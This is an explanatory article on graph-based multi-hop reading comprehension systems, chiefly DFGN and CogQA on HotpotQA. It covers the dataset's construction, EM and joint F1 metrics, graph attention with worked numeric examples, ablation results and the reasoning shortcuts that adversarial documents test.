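# Graph networks for multi-hop reading comprehension (DFGN, CogQA, KGNN, HGN) and how they fare under adversarial tests

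## Multi-hop questions, HotpotQA and graph networks

Multi-hop reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from written text when the answer depends on facts in two or more passages. A hop is one step of reasoning from a known entity or fact to the next. In 2019 and 2020, several research groups built systems that turn the text into a graph, typically with names as nodes and edges between names that occur together. The systems pass information along the edges before choosing an answer. Four of them are DFGN (Dynamically Fused Graph Network), CogQA (Cognitive Graph question answering), KGNN (Knowledge-enhanced Graph Neural Network) and HGN (Hierarchical Graph Network). Their developers tested all four on HotpotQA, a large collection of two-passage questions. Other researchers then doubted that the graph was responsible for the accuracy, or that the systems were reasoning in two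 steps at all.

One HotpotQA question asks what the International Federation of Football History & Statistics (IFFHS) voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The question does not name the father, so a reader first has to find that he is Peter Schmeichel, and then, in a different article, that the IFFHS voted him the World's Best Goalkeeper that year. The federation's profile page, *PETER SCHMEICHEL*, confirms the title for 1992 and 1993. Peter Schmeichel is the bridge entity, the unnamed link between the two facts. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, count reasoning as multi-step only if each intermediate conclusion is a necessary premise for the next.

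The question can be answered without the first conclusion. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, pointed out that a program can find the sentence containing "voted", "IFFHS" and "in 1992" and copy the title from it. The irrelevant passages supplied with the question mention nobody else with an IFFHS title from that year, so the match is unique and the program gets full marks without identifying Kasper's father. They called this a reasoning shortcut and found one in 26 of 50 randomly sampled bridge questions. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about fourteen percentage points either way, but even the low end is a large share of the questions. The count doesn't show whether any particular system takes these shortcuts, so Jiang and Bansal tested this by adding adversarial documents that lead the keyword match to a second, false answer.

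Newer systems sometimes record their intermediate steps more explicitly. *AT²PO* (2026), a paper on training language models to use a search engine over several turns, uses this same Schmeichel question as an example. The model establishes that the father is Peter Schmeichel, then issues a second query containing his name. The graph systems of 2019 and 2020 produced no such query to inspect, although CogQA kept a different kind of record, so researchers had to infer what the systems were doing from their scores.

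### How HotpotQA was built

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions for *HotpotQA* from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They started from Wikipedia's hyperlinks, because when the first paragraph of one article links to another article, the second article's subject can often serve as a bridge. For example, to learn when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, one goes from Radiohead to Thom Yorke and then to his date of birth. Workers saw both paragraphs and had to write a question that needed both. The procedure aimed to produce about three quarters of the questions this way, and these are called bridge questions.

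The rest are comparison questions, such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" Yang and colleagues wrote them by drawing two entities from one of 42 hand-made lists of similar things. They included some yes-or-no questions because these can require reading about both entities. Asking whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK needs only one band's article, whereas asking whether they come from the same country needs both. Jiang and Bansal thought shortcuts were rare in comparison questions, which make up as much as 21% of the development set, and left these questions unchanged in their tests.

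Workers also marked the sentences they had relied on. These supporting facts let researchers train and grade a system on its evidence as well as its answer.

The development and test questions are "hard" in a rather narrow sense. Yang and colleagues set aside 18,089 mostly single-hop questions, then trained a model on the rest and moved the 60% it answered correctly with high confidence into the training data. The development set and the two test sets, with 7,405 questions each, come from what was left. This removed questions that were easy for one 2018 model, but shortcuts remained, since the sample of 50 questions in which Jiang and Bansal found them came from the filtered development set.

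Not every bridge question requires a chain of hops. When Yang and colleagues classified 100 development and test questions by hand, 42 required finding a bridge entity first and then answering a question about it. Another 27 were comparisons, and 15 asked for an entity with several properties, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra". Such a question has no fixed order of hops, and the nickname alone may be enough to answer it. They judged 6 questions answerable from a single paragraph. A later section covers how well trained models do with only one paragraph.

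HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, the system receives ten paragraphs in random order: the two that the worker saw, plus eight irrelevant ones that a search program retrieved from Wikipedia because their word pairs resembled the question's. Workers never saw those eight, so nobody checked whether they contained a plausible wrong answer. In the fullwiki setting, the system has to find the paragraphs itself among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them. The dataset is still in use, and *KGCaRe* (2026), which combines language models with automatically built knowledge graphs, includes 500 questions from the development set in its evaluation.

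### Exact match, F1 and joint F1

Two of the scores, exact match (EM) and F1, come from *SQuAD* (2016), an older single-passage dataset. EM is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the system produced). Both scores are also used for supporting facts, comparing sentences instead of words.

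Yang and colleagues added a joint F1 that multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls before combining them:

$$P^{joint}=P^{ans}P^{sup},\qquad R^{joint}=R^{ans}R^{sup},\qquad \text{joint }F_1=\frac{2P^{joint}R^{joint}}{P^{joint}+R^{joint}}$$

Suppose a system answers the Schmeichel question with "IFFHS World's Best Goalkeeper" and the reference answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper". Three of the system's four words are correct, and they include all three words of the reference. Suppose also that there are two supporting facts, the sentence about Kasper's father and the sentence about the vote, and the system returns only the second.

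| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/3 = 1 | 0.86 |
| Supporting facts | 1/1 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Joint | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.60 |

Joint F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.60. Joint EM is 0 because it requires a perfect answer and a perfect set of sentences. Published figures are averages over all questions, usually multiplied by 100.

Joint F1 penalises a system that takes the shortcut and reports only the sentence it matched. But "Kasper Schmeichel" in the question matches the first supporting sentence and "IFFHS" matches the second, so a system could find both by keyword and score 100 without using either sentence to find the other.

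Yang and colleagues trained a baseline with no graph. Recurrent layers process the words in sequence, and attention layers relate the question to the passages and the passages to themselves. Separate outputs classify the answer as "yes", "no" or a stretch of text, and each sentence as a supporting fact or not. On the distractor test set, the baseline reached an answer F1 of 58.99 and a joint F1 of 41.37; in the fullwiki setting, these fell to 34.40 and 17.85. Crowd workers scored 91.40 and 82.55 on the same two measures for a sample of 1,000 questions.

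Most of the fullwiki loss came from bridge questions. Their answer F1 on the development set dropped from 59.09 to 30.42, while comparison questions lost about four points. A comparison question usually names both of its entities, so a search can find both articles directly. In the bridge example, a system has to learn that Peter Schmeichel is the father before it can search for him by name.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

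The baseline's successors mostly began with an encoder, a pre-trained language model that turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector of numbers. The standard encoder in 2019 was BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Its training on books and Wikipedia involved selecting 15% of the word pieces, masking most of them, and having the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. The larger version has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. Each layer applies self-attention, which recomputes the vector of every word piece as a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the input. The vector for "Schmeichel" therefore differs between a sentence about the son and one about the father.

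Developers can freeze such an encoder or fine-tune it. Freezing keeps the encoder's weights fixed, so training adjusts only the layers added on top, which Devlin and colleagues call the feature-based approach. In fine-tuning, training adjusts all of the encoder's weights along with the new layers. This takes little compute. Starting from the pre-trained model, Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results in an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU.

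Whether the encoder is frozen or fine-tuned matters a good deal when judging graphs. Developers commonly feed the question and the selected paragraphs to BERT as one sequence, so self-attention can already relate a name in one paragraph to the same name in another. If the encoder is frozen, these connections come only from pre-training, and a graph on top may supply links that the task needs. Fine-tuning can adapt the connections to the task, which may leave the graph with nothing to add. An experiment showing that a graph helps a frozen encoder therefore doesn't show that it would help a fine-tuned one.

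### Message passing and graph attention

Graph networks work by message passing. Each node starts with a vector, here usually pooled from the encoder's vectors for that name, and in each round a new vector replaces it, computed from the node's own vector and those of its neighbours. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gives the general form, which for a single round comes to:

$$h_i'=U\Big(h_i,\ \sum_{j\in N_i}M(h_i,h_j,e_{ij})\Big)$$

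Here $h_i$ and $h_i'$ are the vectors of node $i$ before and after the round, $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{ij}$ describes the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$. The function $M$ computes a message from each neighbour, and $U$ combines the sum of these messages with the old vector. Both functions are learned and may differ between rounds.

Graph attention is a version in which learned weights decide how much each neighbour contributes. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, defined it in three steps:

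$$s_{ij}=\text{LeakyReLU}\left(a^{\top}[Wh_i\,\|\,Wh_j]\right),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k\in N_i}\exp(s_{ik})},\qquad h_i'=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in N_i}\alpha_{ij}Wh_j\Big)$$

The matrix $W$ transforms every node's vector in the same way. The vector $a$ turns a pair of transformed vectors, laid end to end, into a score $s_{ij}$. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. The middle formula rescales the scores so that the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for node $i$ add to 1. The new vector is the weighted sum, passed through a nonlinear function $\sigma$. In graph attention the neighbourhood $N_i$ includes node $i$ itself, so a node keeps part of its old content.

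An example with invented numbers has three nodes: Kasper, Peter and IFFHS. One sentence mentions Kasper and Peter, and another mentions Peter and IFFHS, so edges join those two pairs but not Kasper and IFFHS. The first number in each vector represents a connection to Kasper Schmeichel, and the second represents a match with the words about the vote. To keep the arithmetic short, let $W$ leave vectors unchanged, let $\sigma$ leave positive numbers unchanged, and let $a=(0,0,1,0)$, so that a neighbour's score is its first number.

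In round one, Peter's neighbourhood is Kasper (1, 0), Peter (0, 0) and IFFHS (0, 1), with scores 1, 0 and 0. Since $e^1\approx2.718$, the weights are 2.718/4.718 = 0.576 for Kasper and 1/4.718 = 0.212 for each of the others. Peter's new vector is 0.576 × (1, 0) + 0.212 × (0, 0) + 0.212 × (0, 1) = (0.576, 0.212). The neighbourhood of IFFHS is only itself and Peter, both with score 0, so its new vector is (0, 0.5). Round two repeats the calculation with the new vectors. Peter's score is now 0.576, which raises his weight in the IFFHS update to 0.64, so the first number for IFFHS becomes 0.64 × 0.576 = 0.37.

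| Node | Start | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasper | (1, 0) | (0.73, 0) | (0.66, 0.10) |
| Peter | (0, 0) | (0.58, 0.21) | (0.52, 0.18) |
| IFFHS | (0, 1) | (0, 0.50) | (0.37, 0.32) |

Information about Kasper takes two rounds to reach the IFFHS node, because the only path runs through Peter. Graphs are attractive for multi-hop questions because their edges lay out the route that the reasoning is supposed to follow. But in the starting column, the IFFHS node has a 1 in second position before any message arrives. An output layer that had learned to rely on that number could pick out the right sentence without the graph, so the existence of a path through Peter doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

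The edges are also the only difference between this calculation and self-attention. Veličković and colleagues noted that the layer drops all structural information if every node can attend to every other. In the example, an extra edge between Kasper and IFFHS would carry Kasper's signal to IFFHS in the first round.

### Graph readers for WikiHop

Before 2019, graph readers mostly worked on an easier task, choosing an answer from a list. Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, built the WikiHop dataset from Wikidata, a database of facts, and gave each query a list of possible answers. For the country of the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, the options include Iran, India, Pakistan and Somalia. Song, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced the MHQA-GRN system in *Exploring Graph-structured Passage Representation for Multi-hop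 Reading Comprehension with Graph Neural Networks*. Its graph joins mentions of the same entity, pronouns to the names they stand for, and different names that occur close together. The system reached 65.4% accuracy on the WikiHop test set. Entity-GCN, from De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2018), in *Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks*, reached 67.6% with a frozen ELMo encoder and separate message functions for different types of edge. (De Cao and colleagues call each round of message passing a "hop", which is not the sense used here, because two rounds allow a two-step inference but do not guarantee one.) The graph's contribution was modest in both systems. On the development set, Song and colleagues' model scored 62.8% against 61.0% for the same reader without a graph, and removing message passing from Entity-GCN lowered its accuracy from 65.1% to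 62.4%. Both systems choose among the listed candidates by scoring their mentions in the text. Xiao, Qu and colleagues (2019) observed in *Dynamically Fused Graph Network for Multi-hop Reasoning* that this method does not carry over to HotpotQA, because HotpotQA supplies no list and the answer may be a phrase that is not a node in the graph.

DFGN and the other three systems therefore had to pass information from the graph back to the text or find another way to produce a free-form answer, and each did so differently. Encoders were improving at the same time, so a higher score than the previous year's system is weak evidence that a graph helps. Shao, Cui and colleagues (2020) raised this issue in *Is Graph Structure Necessary for Multi-hop Question Answering?* Evaluating each of the four systems means finding out whether the graph causes the gain in accuracy and whether the gain survives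 when the shortcuts are blocked.

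## DFGN: a soft mask that moves across an entity graph

DFGN builds a graph of the names in the text and, at each step, applies a soft mask, which gives every name a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much information it passes to its neighbours. The mask is meant to start high for names in the question and then move to the names those lead to. Xiao and colleagues based this on how a person might read, starting from something the question mentions, looking at the surrounding words, following a related name and repeating the step until an answer turns up. *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2021) likewise describes DFGN as repeatedly performing one-hop reasoning over the entity graph, but the developers' own measurements support a weaker description.

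Xiao and colleagues published DFGN at the July 2019 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Later papers usually cite it as "Qiu et al." because the proceedings list Lin Qiu first. The team tested DFGN only in the distractor setting because they regarded the fullwiki setting as mainly a retrieval problem.

### From ten paragraphs to an entity graph

DFGN first discards most of the irrelevant text. A BERT model takes the question and one paragraph as input and scores the paragraph's relevance between 0 and 1. In training, the correct score is 1 for any paragraph that contains a supporting fact. DFGN keeps the paragraphs that score above 0.1 and joins them into one text. This low threshold favours recall (97%) over precision (69%). If both figures are measured over paragraphs, DFGN keeps just under three paragraphs per question on average.

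The selector processes each paragraph separately. For the Schmeichel question, it has to select the article on Peter without the information that he is Kasper's father. Its recall is 97%, so the wording of the question must usually be enough to identify the second paragraph. The selector therefore does much of the searching before DFGN builds the graph.

The Stanford CoreNLP toolkit then finds the names of people, organisations and locations in the remaining text. Each occurrence of a name becomes a node, up to a maximum of 40, and three rules supply the edges:

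- An edge joins two names in the same sentence.
- An edge joins two occurrences of exactly the same name, wherever they are.
- An edge joins the name in a paragraph's title to every other name in that paragraph.

Only the second rule can connect different paragraphs. It would fail if one article had "Peter Schmeichel" and the other gave only a fuller form of his name. Xiao and colleagues left pronouns out, since linking "he" to a name adds wrong edges as well as useful ones. The graphs are sparse, with an average of 3.52 edges per node. Dates, numbers and the titles of prizes are not nodes, so the graph doesn't contain the answer to many questions.

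### Inside a fusion block

A second BERT model, the encoder, processes the question and the selected text as one sequence. A bi-attention layer then compares every word of the question with every word of the text and mixes their vectors according to how well they match. Neither step uses the graph. Shao and colleagues describe the encoder in the original DFGN as frozen, so only the layers added on top of it were trained for the task.

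The result goes into a fusion block, which is meant to carry out one hop. The standard DFGN has two of them in a row. Each block starts by giving every node a vector, made from the average and the maximum of the vectors of the words in that name. It then computes the mask:

$$m_i=\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\tilde q^{\top}Ve_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad \tilde e_i=m_ie_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector of node $i$, $\tilde q$ is the average of the question's word vectors, $V$ is a learned matrix and $d = 300$ is the size of the word vectors. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a match score of 2 gives a mask value of 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Multiplying by $m_i$ shrinks the vectors of names that don't match the question. The mask values need not add to 1, so several names can have values near 1 at once, as they must when a question mentions two entities.

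The masked vectors then pass along the edges by a variant of graph attention:

$$h_i=U\tilde e_i+b,\qquad s_{ij}=\text{LeakyReLU}\left(w^{\top}[h_i\,\|\,h_j]\right)$$

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k\exp(s_{ik})},\qquad e_i'=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in N_i}\alpha_{ji}h_j\Big)$$

The matrix $U$ and the vectors $b$ and $w$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The order of the indices in the last formula means that the weights on the messages a node sends add to 1, whereas in standard graph attention the weights on the messages a node receives add to 1. Each name in DFGN therefore divides its information among its neighbours, and a name with several open neighbours can collect more than a single share. A node with a mask value of 0 still sends the vector $b$, but this is the same for all nodes and carries no information about the name.

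Another bi-attention layer then mixes the new node vectors into the question's word vectors. The next block computes its mask from this revised question, so the mask can move. If the first block has passed information from Kasper to Peter, the revised question may match Peter's name better than the original did.

The other update passes information from the graph back to the text. DFGN attaches each node's new vector to the words of the name that the node represents, then runs an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, over the whole text. The LSTM can carry information from a name to nearby words, for instance from "IFFHS" to the title of the award. The next block builds its node vectors from this updated text.

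After the last block, four more LSTMs predict, in order, the supporting facts, the start of the answer, its end, and the answer type (yes, no or a stretch of text). Each receives the text vectors along with outputs from earlier stages, so the answer prediction can use the predicted supporting facts. The answer is not restricted to those facts, because the start and end predictors still receive the whole selected text and can mark an answer in a sentence that the first LSTM did not label as a supporting fact.

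### Training the masks by breadth-first search

HotpotQA marks the supporting sentences but not the route from one name to the next, so Xiao and colleagues had no correct masks to train on and made substitutes. The target for the first block is 1 for names detected in the question and 0 for the rest. For later blocks, a breadth-first search starts from those names and marks the nodes it reaches, moving outwards one layer of edges at a time. Training adds a penalty for differences between the predicted masks and these targets, unless no name was found in the question.

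The search treats all neighbours as equally good targets, whether or not they are useful. If Kasper's node has edges to Peter, a football club and a town, all three are targets. The penalty therefore trains the mask to move outwards from the question, and DFGN has to learn from the answers and supporting facts which neighbours to move towards. Because the mask's movement from block to block is partly a product of this penalty, it is weak evidence that the system has found the bridge entity.

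### Two blocks on one question

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the process with the question "Who used a Barrack buster to shoot down a British Army Lynx helicopter?" One supporting sentence describes Barrack busters, improvised mortars that the engineering group of the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) developed in the 1990s. The other reports that the IRA shot down a British Army Lynx in Northern Ireland in March 1994. They report that the first mask selects "Barrack" and "British Army Lynx", and the second selects the mentions of the IRA in both paragraphs, which connect the two lines of reasoning.

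A reduced version of the graph has four nodes in a row: Barrack, the IRA in the mortar sentence, the IRA in the helicopter sentence, and the Lynx. The mask values and vectors below are invented for illustration. The first number in each vector represents information about the mortar and the second, information about the helicopter, so Barrack starts at (1, 0), the Lynx at (0, 1) and both IRA nodes at (0, 0). Suppose that each node divides its information equally among its neighbours, including itself, and that the learned matrices and the steps between blocks change nothing.

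| Node | Mask 1 | After block 1 | Mask 2 | After block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrack | 0.9 | (0.45, 0) | 0.1 | (0.14, 0) |
| IRA (mortar sentence) | 0.1 | (0.45, 0) | 0.8 | (0.14, 0.12) |
| IRA (helicopter sentence) | 0.1 | (0, 0.45) | 0.8 | (0.12, 0.14) |
| British Army Lynx | 0.9 | (0, 0.45) | 0.1 | (0, 0.14) |

In block one, the mask cuts Barrack's vector to (0.9, 0). Half of this stays and half goes to the neighbouring IRA node. In block two, the mask cuts that node's vector from (0.45, 0) to (0.36, 0), which splits equally three ways, so 0.12 goes to the other paragraph. After two blocks, only the IRA nodes hold both kinds of information, so a predictor could use this to identify the answer.

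The model could also recognise the answer without any of this. The helicopter sentence states who shot the helicopter down, so a reader who has never heard of a Barrack buster can copy the answer from it. The example is supposed to show two lines of reasoning meeting, but the question has this shortcut.

### Scores and ablations

DFGN's first entry on the HotpotQA leaderboard, on 1 March 2019, took second place with a joint F1 of 58.23 on the distractor test set. An entry on 22 April with a better entity recogniser reached 59.82. The leaderboard lists the baseline at 40.16, below the 41.37 in the paper by Yang and colleagues.

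| Entry | Date | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | October 2018 | 59.02 | 64.49 | 40.16 |
| QFE | November 2018 | 68.06 | 84.49 | 59.61 |
| DFGN, first entry | March 2019 | 68.49 | 81.06 | 58.23 |
| BERT Plus | March 2019 | 69.76 | 80.74 | 58.23 |
| DFGN, second entry | April 2019 | 69.69 | 81.62 | 59.82 |

DFGN's lead of almost 20 points over the baseline is weak evidence that graphs help, because the baseline has no BERT encoder or paragraph selector. Three days after DFGN's first entry, BERT Plus, which has no linked paper, happened to get exactly the same joint F1. Later entries have surpassed these scores, and the best distractor entry on the leaderboard in June 2025 was Beam Retrieval, submitted in August 2023, with a joint F1 of 77.54.

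Ablations, in which developers remove one part of a system and measure what is lost, are more informative. Xiao and colleagues reported answer scores on the development set:

| Version | Answer EM | Answer F1 | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DFGN, two fusion blocks | 55.42 | 69.23 | |
| No soft mask | 54.64 | 68.25 | −0.98 |
| No breadth-first supervision | 54.48 | 68.15 | −1.08 |
| No question update | 54.44 | 67.98 | −1.25 |
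| One fusion block | 54.14 | 67.70 | −1.53 |
| No flow from entities to words | 53.91 | 67.45 | −1.78 |
| No fusion blocks | 53.44 | 67.11 | −2.12 |
| No fusion blocks, no bi-attention | 50.03 | 62.83 | −6.40 |

Removing DFGN's fusion blocks takes away the graph, the mask and the hops, and lowers its score by about two points, to 67.11. The baseline scores 58.28 on the same questions, so DFGN keeps about four fifths of its lead. Removing bi-attention as well lowers the score by a further 4.28 points, twice as much as removing both blocks. Bi-attention matches words in the question with words in the text, which reasoning shortcuts also rely on.

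Even the two-point gain may not come entirely from the graph. Each block includes an LSTM that reads the whole text, so removing the blocks also removes layers of ordinary sequence processing. A fair comparison would keep the LSTMs and remove only the edges. The closest version in the table removes the flow from entities to words. It presumably keeps the blocks but stops the graph's results from reaching the text. It scores 67.45, barely more than the version with no blocks, which suggests that the extra layers are not the main source of the gain.

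Xiao and colleagues took the drop in score from using one block instead of two as a sign that multi-hop reasoning matters. The second block adds more than the first, 1.53 points against 0.59, as one would expect if the questions need two steps. But an average over 7,405 questions has a standard error of up to about half a point, and they reported only one figure for each version. Comparing versions on the same questions reduces that error somewhat, but it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. The total gain of two points is probably real, though the ranking of the individual parts could easily change in a second run. Removing the mask lowered the score by practically the same amount as removing only its supervision, so the mask may be useless without the supervision.

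The second leaderboard entry suggests that the graph helps. It used a better entity recogniser, which affects only the graph, and its answer F1 on the test set was 1.2 points higher. If nothing else changed between the two entries, the graph was contributing something and a more complete graph contributed more. But both entries used a frozen encoder. When Shao and colleagues rebuilt DFGN with a fine-tuned encoder, the gain from the graph disappeared, as a later section discusses.

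Xiao and colleagues also varied the text that DFGN reads:

| Text supplied | Baseline answer F1 | DFGN answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten paragraphs | 58.28 | 69.23 |
| The two relevant paragraphs | 63.58 | 69.15 |
| The supporting facts only | 66.98 | 71.67 |

Removing the eight irrelevant paragraphs improves the baseline by more than five points but doesn't help DFGN. Xiao and colleagues concluded that DFGN is not very sensitive to noise. The paragraph selector is enough to explain this, since it removes most of the irrelevant text before the rest of DFGN reads anything, while the baseline has to read all ten paragraphs. When both models read only the supporting facts, DFGN's lead shrinks from eleven points to under five, so more than half of its advantage seems to come from finding the right text. The selector does much of this one paragraph at a time.

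### Do the paths explain the answers?

Xiao and colleagues claimed that DFGN produces interpretable reasoning chains as well as answers. To test this, they defined a path as the series of nodes that information visits, one more than the number of blocks. With two blocks, a path has three nodes, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and its score is the product of the masks and attention weights along the way:

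$$\text{score}(P)=m^{(1)}_{p_1}\,\alpha^{(1)}_{p_1p_2}\,m^{(2)}_{p_2}\,\alpha^{(2)}_{p_2p_3}$$

In the invented example, the path from the Lynx through the IRA in the helicopter sentence to the IRA in the mortar sentence scores 0.9 × 1/2 × 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.12. This is also the amount of helicopter information that reaches the mortar sentence, so a high score means that a lot of information passes along the path.

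They then checked whether the best paths pass through the supporting facts. This is impossible for 31.3% of development questions, because the recogniser found no name in at least one supporting sentence, leaving that sentence without a node. They therefore measured only the other 68.7%. A path "hits" a sentence if it visits any name in it. This standard is lenient, as a sentence may contain several names unrelated to the question.

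| Highest-scoring paths counted | Questions with every supporting sentence hit | Average share of supporting sentences hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 37.3% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 46.1% |
| 5 | 29.8% | 58.4% |
| 10 | 41.0% | 66.4% |

The top path covers all the evidence for about one question in fourteen. With the questions set aside counted, that is 5% of the development set, and ten paths together cover 28%. If every question had exactly two supporting sentences, the top path would include only one of them about 60% of the time and neither about 33% of the time. DFGN gives exactly the right answer to 55% of questions in the same development set, so for most of its correct answers the top path can't be a complete account of the evidence.

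Xiao and colleagues still called this information flow reliable. They gave no figure for paths chosen at random, so it isn't clear how much the masks and attention weights improve on chance. The average graph has 174.7 paths of this length, so the top ten are a small fraction, but many of the others may run through the same few sentences.

The measure is also harsh on questions with more supporting sentences than a three-node path can visit. It is harsh on comparison questions too, because they start from two entities that may have no connection in the text, and a single path can't be expected to visit both. Xiao and colleagues named comparison questions as a problem for future work. A breakdown by question type would have shown how much these cases lower the scores. Without one, a low score for the top path doesn't prove that DFGN failed to use both facts, but it does rule out presenting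 that path to a user as the reason for an answer.

The published examples raise the same doubt. For the helicopter question, the top chain is "British Army Lynx, Provisional Irish Republican Army, IRA". Each step joins two differently worded names, which the edge rules connect only if they appear in the same paragraph, so the chain never leaves the paragraph about the helicopter. The second mask may have highlighted the IRA in both paragraphs, as Xiao and colleagues say, but the highest-scoring path didn't use that link between the paragraphs.

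The paper's other example shows a failure. The question asks which empire came before the one that Farrukhzad Khosrau V ruled from March to April 631. One supporting sentence says that he was king of the Sasanian Empire, and the other says that the Sasanian Empire succeeded the Parthian Empire. The entity recogniser missed the king's name, which was the only possible starting point for a chain. DFGN therefore had no chain to report, but it still gave the correct answer, "Parthian Empire".

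The graph broke down here, as Xiao and colleagues discuss, so the correct answer must have come from another part of the model. The most likely source is the encoder and bi-attention, which could match "succeeded" and "empire" in the question with the same words in the second sentence. If DFGN often works like this, a false sentence with the right keywords should lead it to a wrong answer, and it should sometimes answer the full question but fail on the first hop when asked separately. Later sections report how DFGN did on both kinds of test.

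## CogQA: a graph that grows as the system reads Wikipedia

CogQA starts with a few names from the question and adds nodes to its graph as it reads, so it finds text and builds the graph in the same process. DFGN instead builds its graph once, from paragraphs that a selector has already chosen. In *Cognitive Graph for Multi-Hop Reading Comprehension at Scale*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2019) designed CogQA for the fullwiki setting, which Xiao and colleagues had not addressed.

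CogQA takes the names of its two parts from dual-process theory in psychology, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. In CogQA, System 1 is a BERT model that reads one article at a time. System 2 carries sentences from one article to the next and combines the results with a graph network. The analogy is loose, since System 2 is also a neural network that updates vectors, and BERT turns out to do much of the connecting between facts.

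### The reading loop

CogQA keeps a list of frontier nodes, which are nodes waiting to be read. At the start, these are the entities named in the question. It then repeats six steps:

1. Take a node from the frontier.
2. Collect its clues, the sentences in earlier articles that mention it. A starting node has none.
3. Fetch the opening paragraph of its Wikipedia article, if there is one.
4. Give BERT the question, the clues and the paragraph as one sequence. BERT produces a vector for the node and, unless the node is itself a candidate answer, marks names to follow next and candidate answers in the paragraph.
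5. Add the new names and candidates to the graph, each with an edge from the current node. A name must have its own article to become a node. New nodes join the frontier, and so do old nodes that have gained an edge, because the edge brings a new clue.
6. Update the node vectors with the graph network.

The loop ends when the frontier is empty or the graph reaches a size limit. A predictor then chooses among the candidate answers.

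BERT extracts candidate answers and names to follow separately because they have to meet different criteria. A candidate answer should suit the question word, such as a place for "where", while a name to follow should fit a description in the question. CogQA discards any span that scores lower than the marker at the start of the sequence, which allows it to reject a whole paragraph.

Ding and colleagues trained the extraction step on HotpotQA's relevant paragraphs, where they had located the names and answers by approximate string matching, and added irrelevant paragraphs as negative examples. A second stage trained the choice of answer and also updated BERT's weights, so CogQA's encoder is fine-tuned, unlike the original DFGN's. In notes to the source code for *Cognitive Graph for Multi-Hop Reading Comprehension*, they add that they used a separate, similar model to find the starting entities,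 and that results are relatively sensitive to the number of negative examples and the number of spans kept.

### One question through the loop

Ding and colleagues illustrate CogQA with a question that asks for the director of a 2003 film with scenes shot at the Quality Cafe in Los Angeles. The city had two Quality Cafes, a jazz club and a diner, and both become starting nodes. The loop could run in this order:

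| Node read | Clue from an earlier article | What BERT extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | None | Nothing |
| Quality Cafe (jazz club) | None | Nothing |
| Quality Cafe (diner) | None | *Old School* and *Gone in 60 Seconds*, as names to follow |
| *Old School* | The diner was a location for the film | Todd Phillips, as a candidate answer |
| *Gone in 60 Seconds* | The diner was a location for the film | Dominic Sena, as a candidate answer |

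CogQA then reads about the two candidate directors, using the sentence that names each one as a clue. *Old School* came out in 2003 and *Gone in 60 Seconds* in 2000, so the answer is Todd Phillips, the director of *Old School*. *Language hooks* (2024), a paper on giving language models access to tools, includes the same question in a prompt, with a solution that goes from the list of films to the release date and the director.

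The last step has a shortcut, since "2003 film" and "director" in the question match the sentence about Phillips. But many films came out in 2003, so those words aren't enough for a system searching all of Wikipedia to find the right article. The system needs the first hop for that, even if it could then choose between the two directors without it.

### The graph network and the answer predictor

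System 2 updates all the node vectors with two formulas:

$$\Delta=\sigma\left((AD^{-1})^{\top}\,\sigma(XW_1)\right),\qquad X'=\sigma(XW_2+\Delta)$$

Each row of $X$ is one node's vector, which starts as BERT's output for that node. The entry $A_{ij}$ of the matrix $A$ is 1 if an edge runs from node $i$ to node $j$ and 0 otherwise. $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of edges coming into each node. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Dividing by $D$ averages the incoming messages, so each node adds the mean of its predecessors' transformed vectors to its own. All predecessors count equally because the model uses no soft mask or attention here.

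In an example with invented numbers, the first number in each vector represents a connection to the Quality Cafe and the second represents a match with "2003 film". The diner starts at (1, 0), *Old School* at (0, 1), and the other film and both directors at (0, 0). Suppose the learned matrices leave vectors unchanged and $\sigma$ leaves positive numbers unchanged. After one round, *Old School* has (1, 1) and Phillips has (0, 1). After two rounds, Phillips has (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (1, 2), while Sena has only (1, 0), which came from the diner through *Gone in 60 Seconds*.

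The predictor $F$, a small network with two layers, gives each candidate a score, and CogQA returns the one with the highest:

$$\text{answer}=\underset{\text{answer node }x}{\arg\max}\;F(X[x])$$

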